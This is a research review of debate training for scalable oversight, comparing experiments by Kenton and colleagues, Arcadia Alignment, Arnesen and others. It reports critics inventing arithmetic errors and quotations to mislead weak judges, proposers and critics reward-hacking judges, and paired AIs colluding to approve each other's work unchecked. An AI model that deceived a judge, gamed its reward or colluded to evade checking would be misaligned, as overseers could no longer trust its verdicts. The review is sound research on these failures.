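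The exception was a critic told to mislead a weaker judge. To weaken the judge, the team turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training did not correct this. The judge often believed the critic and became less reliable, although the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

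This may be because the two halves of the critic's instruction affected its reward differently. The prompt told the critic to defend wrong solutions, which would lower its reward, and to invent flaws in correct ones, which would raise its reward if the judge believed them. Training would therefore discourage the first behaviour but not the second. Even without a misleading prompt, critics facing the weakened judge learned to make up quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem.

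Training favoured whatever persuaded the judge, which was usually a right answer from the proposer but sometimes a false accusation from the critic, so it didn't make the models honest in general. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

When the judge was weak, letting the proposer rebut the critique raised its accuracy nearly to the level it reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. A rebuttal added nothing with the normal judge. But the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in some rebuttals.

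### A critic that wins too easily

The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The proposer learns very little from a reward that is nearly always 0. If the judge rejects every solution, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one, so training does not favour right answers. The team therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the critic to hack its reward unless designers restrict what the critic can do.

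Around the same time, another team trained proposers and critics on mathematics. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. The critics used harsh, emotional language to declare solutions inadequate. In one version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then used its last turn to attack the solution, when the proposer could no longer reply.

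A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge now accepts only 5% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. It rejects nearly every right solution, but a right solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training can use that difference if it is large enough to detect over the noise. Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy are therefore separate measures, and a protocol can fail on one while succeeding on the other.

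Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judge may have stayed reliable because, compared with the other team, they used harder problems, stronger models and a starting model with more room to improve. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so that team limited how much it could write while reasoning. Neither experiment tested tasks without an agreed answer, such as comparing research plans.

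In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried two gentler versions of the protocol. One allowed draws, which presumably let a critic agree without losing outright. The other used a critic that did not train alongside the proposer. Neither did better than having no critic, and sometimes they did worse. The team concludes that the critic has to learn along with the proposer, probably because a proposer can learn to exploit a critic that never changes.

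Two ways of helping the judge without a critic also failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the proposer hacked it even faster. Asking for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and reward hacking eventually became worse than in the baseline.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Training is expensive, so some researchers imitate its effect by selecting from many samples. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate which solutions would win if, for example, the proposer submitted the best of ten solutions and the critic submitted the most damaging of ten critiques.

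If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the solution with rank *k* is the best of *n* random draws is

(*k* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite wins about 18% of the time. More draws raise that percentage, much as more training favours arguments the judge likes.

The main experiments covered 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions, as we would expect from reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the decline. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference overall.

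That seems to contradict the finding by Kenton and colleagues that the critic must train too, but the two methods apply different amounts of pressure. Selection can only pick from what the model already writes, whereas training can teach it a trick that works on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at mathematics did. Training might teach a proposer to beat a fixed critic in a way that selection would never reveal.

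The critics in Arcadia Alignment's experiments were also adversarial from the start, because their prompt forbade them to concede. The results suggest that an adversarial prompt may be enough when optimisation is light, but they don't show that a cooperative critic would do as well.

One of the researchers reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Choosing the harshest critique helped little, except in programming with rebuttals. Some of a critic's benefit may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's score rather than from opposition.

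Stronger critiques did help on some problems. One program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, so it found no mistake in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique led to the right verdict with the wrong number, so a judge that checked only whether the critique disagreed with the formula would not have learned whether to trust this critic again.

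An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako also gave mixed results. They kept the solutions fixed and chose the highest-reward draft of four for each argument. On visual puzzles with a single proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1% with one pair of models, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming tasks, two similar comparisons slightly favoured consultancy.

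### What an opponent changes during training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first evidence that training debaters could help a judge, using debaters with assigned sides. An earlier attempt by another researcher to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. The 2024 experiments used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The researchers had a small Llama model write two versions of each speech, estimated how confident the judge would be in the speaker's side after each, and adjusted the model towards the more convincing one.

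In this experiment, debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultants, trained the same way but without opponents, also learned to convince the judge more often, but did not make it more accurate. The judge had been trained beforehand on human verdicts to make it less inclined to agree with whatever it read.

Debate and consultancy training produced different habits. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' success also carried over to a judge they had not trained with. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants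 had partly learned the weaknesses of the judge they trained with.

Refutation doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading separate cases from two consultants, one for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues think part of the opponent's effect came during training, because unsupported claims do worse beside a speech with evidence. Their debaters could not choose which answer to defend, so the experiment measured the judge's accuracy, not whether the AI learned to answer questions correctly. Quotations were also unusually valuable because the judge could not see the story.

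### Rewards that allow agreement

A designer who wants an honest broker could stop rewarding the critic for every vote against the proposer. The mixed scheme that Elasky and colleagues proposed does this by giving no reward when the critic and proposer agree, and penalizing both if they agree on a wrong answer. The team has so far only announced plans to train on it.

A simple calculation shows when such a critic would tell the truth. Suppose it gains one point if its objection succeeds and loses one if it fails. Let *q* be the chance that the judge accepts the answer despite the objection. The critic's expected reward for objecting is

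(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

A critic that agrees with a right answer earns 0, or slightly less if it risks the joint penalty. If the judge still accepts the right answer 80% of the time after an objection, objecting earns −0.6 on average, so the critic should agree. If a harsh objection lowers that chance to 20%, objecting earns +0.6 on average, and the critic has a reason to attack an answer it knows is right. Under the constant-sum reward, a critic would object in both cases. The mixed scheme therefore rewards honesty when the judge usually recognises a bad objection, but does little to discourage bad objections when the judge is as gullible as the one in the other team's experiment.

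The scheme may also teach the proposer to write correct answers that look suspicious, because an answer that everyone accepts earns it nothing, while one that provokes a failed objection earns it a point. And if the true answers aren't available during training, the judge has to decide when both AIs are wrong. If a weak judge tends to accept whatever they agree on, the joint penalty will rarely apply when they agree on a wrong answer.

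Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the truth would be more fully cooperative. Kenton and colleagues tried this with solutions from a fixed model. They used the true answers to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, whether the critic had to defend a solution or attack it. The critic learned slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying the solutions as right or wrong itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it was able to tell them apart. Its difficulty was convincing the judge, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

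Of these experiments, this one is closest to the collaborative reward in Chen and colleagues' model, where an AI is rewarded for informing the judge about the true answer. The experiment also needs an answer key. A designer could train a critic on questions with known answers and then use it on others, but the experiment did not test whether honesty learned on one kind of question carries over to another.

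Sharing a reward between the AIs can also discourage them from reporting errors. If both earn a point when the judge approves their answer, a critic that finds a bug loses a point by reporting it. The two can then earn points by agreeing on a mistake, even if neither plans to deceive the judge.

A related experiment shows how a shared reward can discourage checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AIs that reviewed each other's work over many rounds and shared a reward for right verdicts. The rules allowed an AI to approve work only after seeing its partner's full record of how it was done, but the record was too long to send. At first the AIs followed the rules and rejected the work. Because the work was usually right, they were repeatedly told that their rejections were mistaken, and they ended up approving each other's work unchecked in about two thirds of the rounds.

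These AIs changed their behaviour by remembering feedback, not through training, and most of the work they approved was correct. Trusting a competent partner had earned them more than checking. The team then trained them on a different reward, which depended on whether they had seen the evidence as well as on the verdict, and unchecked approval almost disappeared. That solution is better suited to tasks with a definite record to inspect, such as a program's test output, than to tasks where the dispute is about what the evidence means.

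A constant-sum reward discourages this kind of agreement, since the critic loses reward whenever it lets through a bad answer it could have attacked. Kenton and colleagues warn that this works only if both AIs try to win. They recommend starting debate training before models become misaligned, because misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

More sophisticated incentives can also fail in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied what AIs learn in prover-estimator debate, in which one AI assigns probabilities to the parts of another's argument. In theory, the rewards favour honest play, but the AIs learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information. A proof about the best strategies under a reward doesn't guarantee that training will find them.
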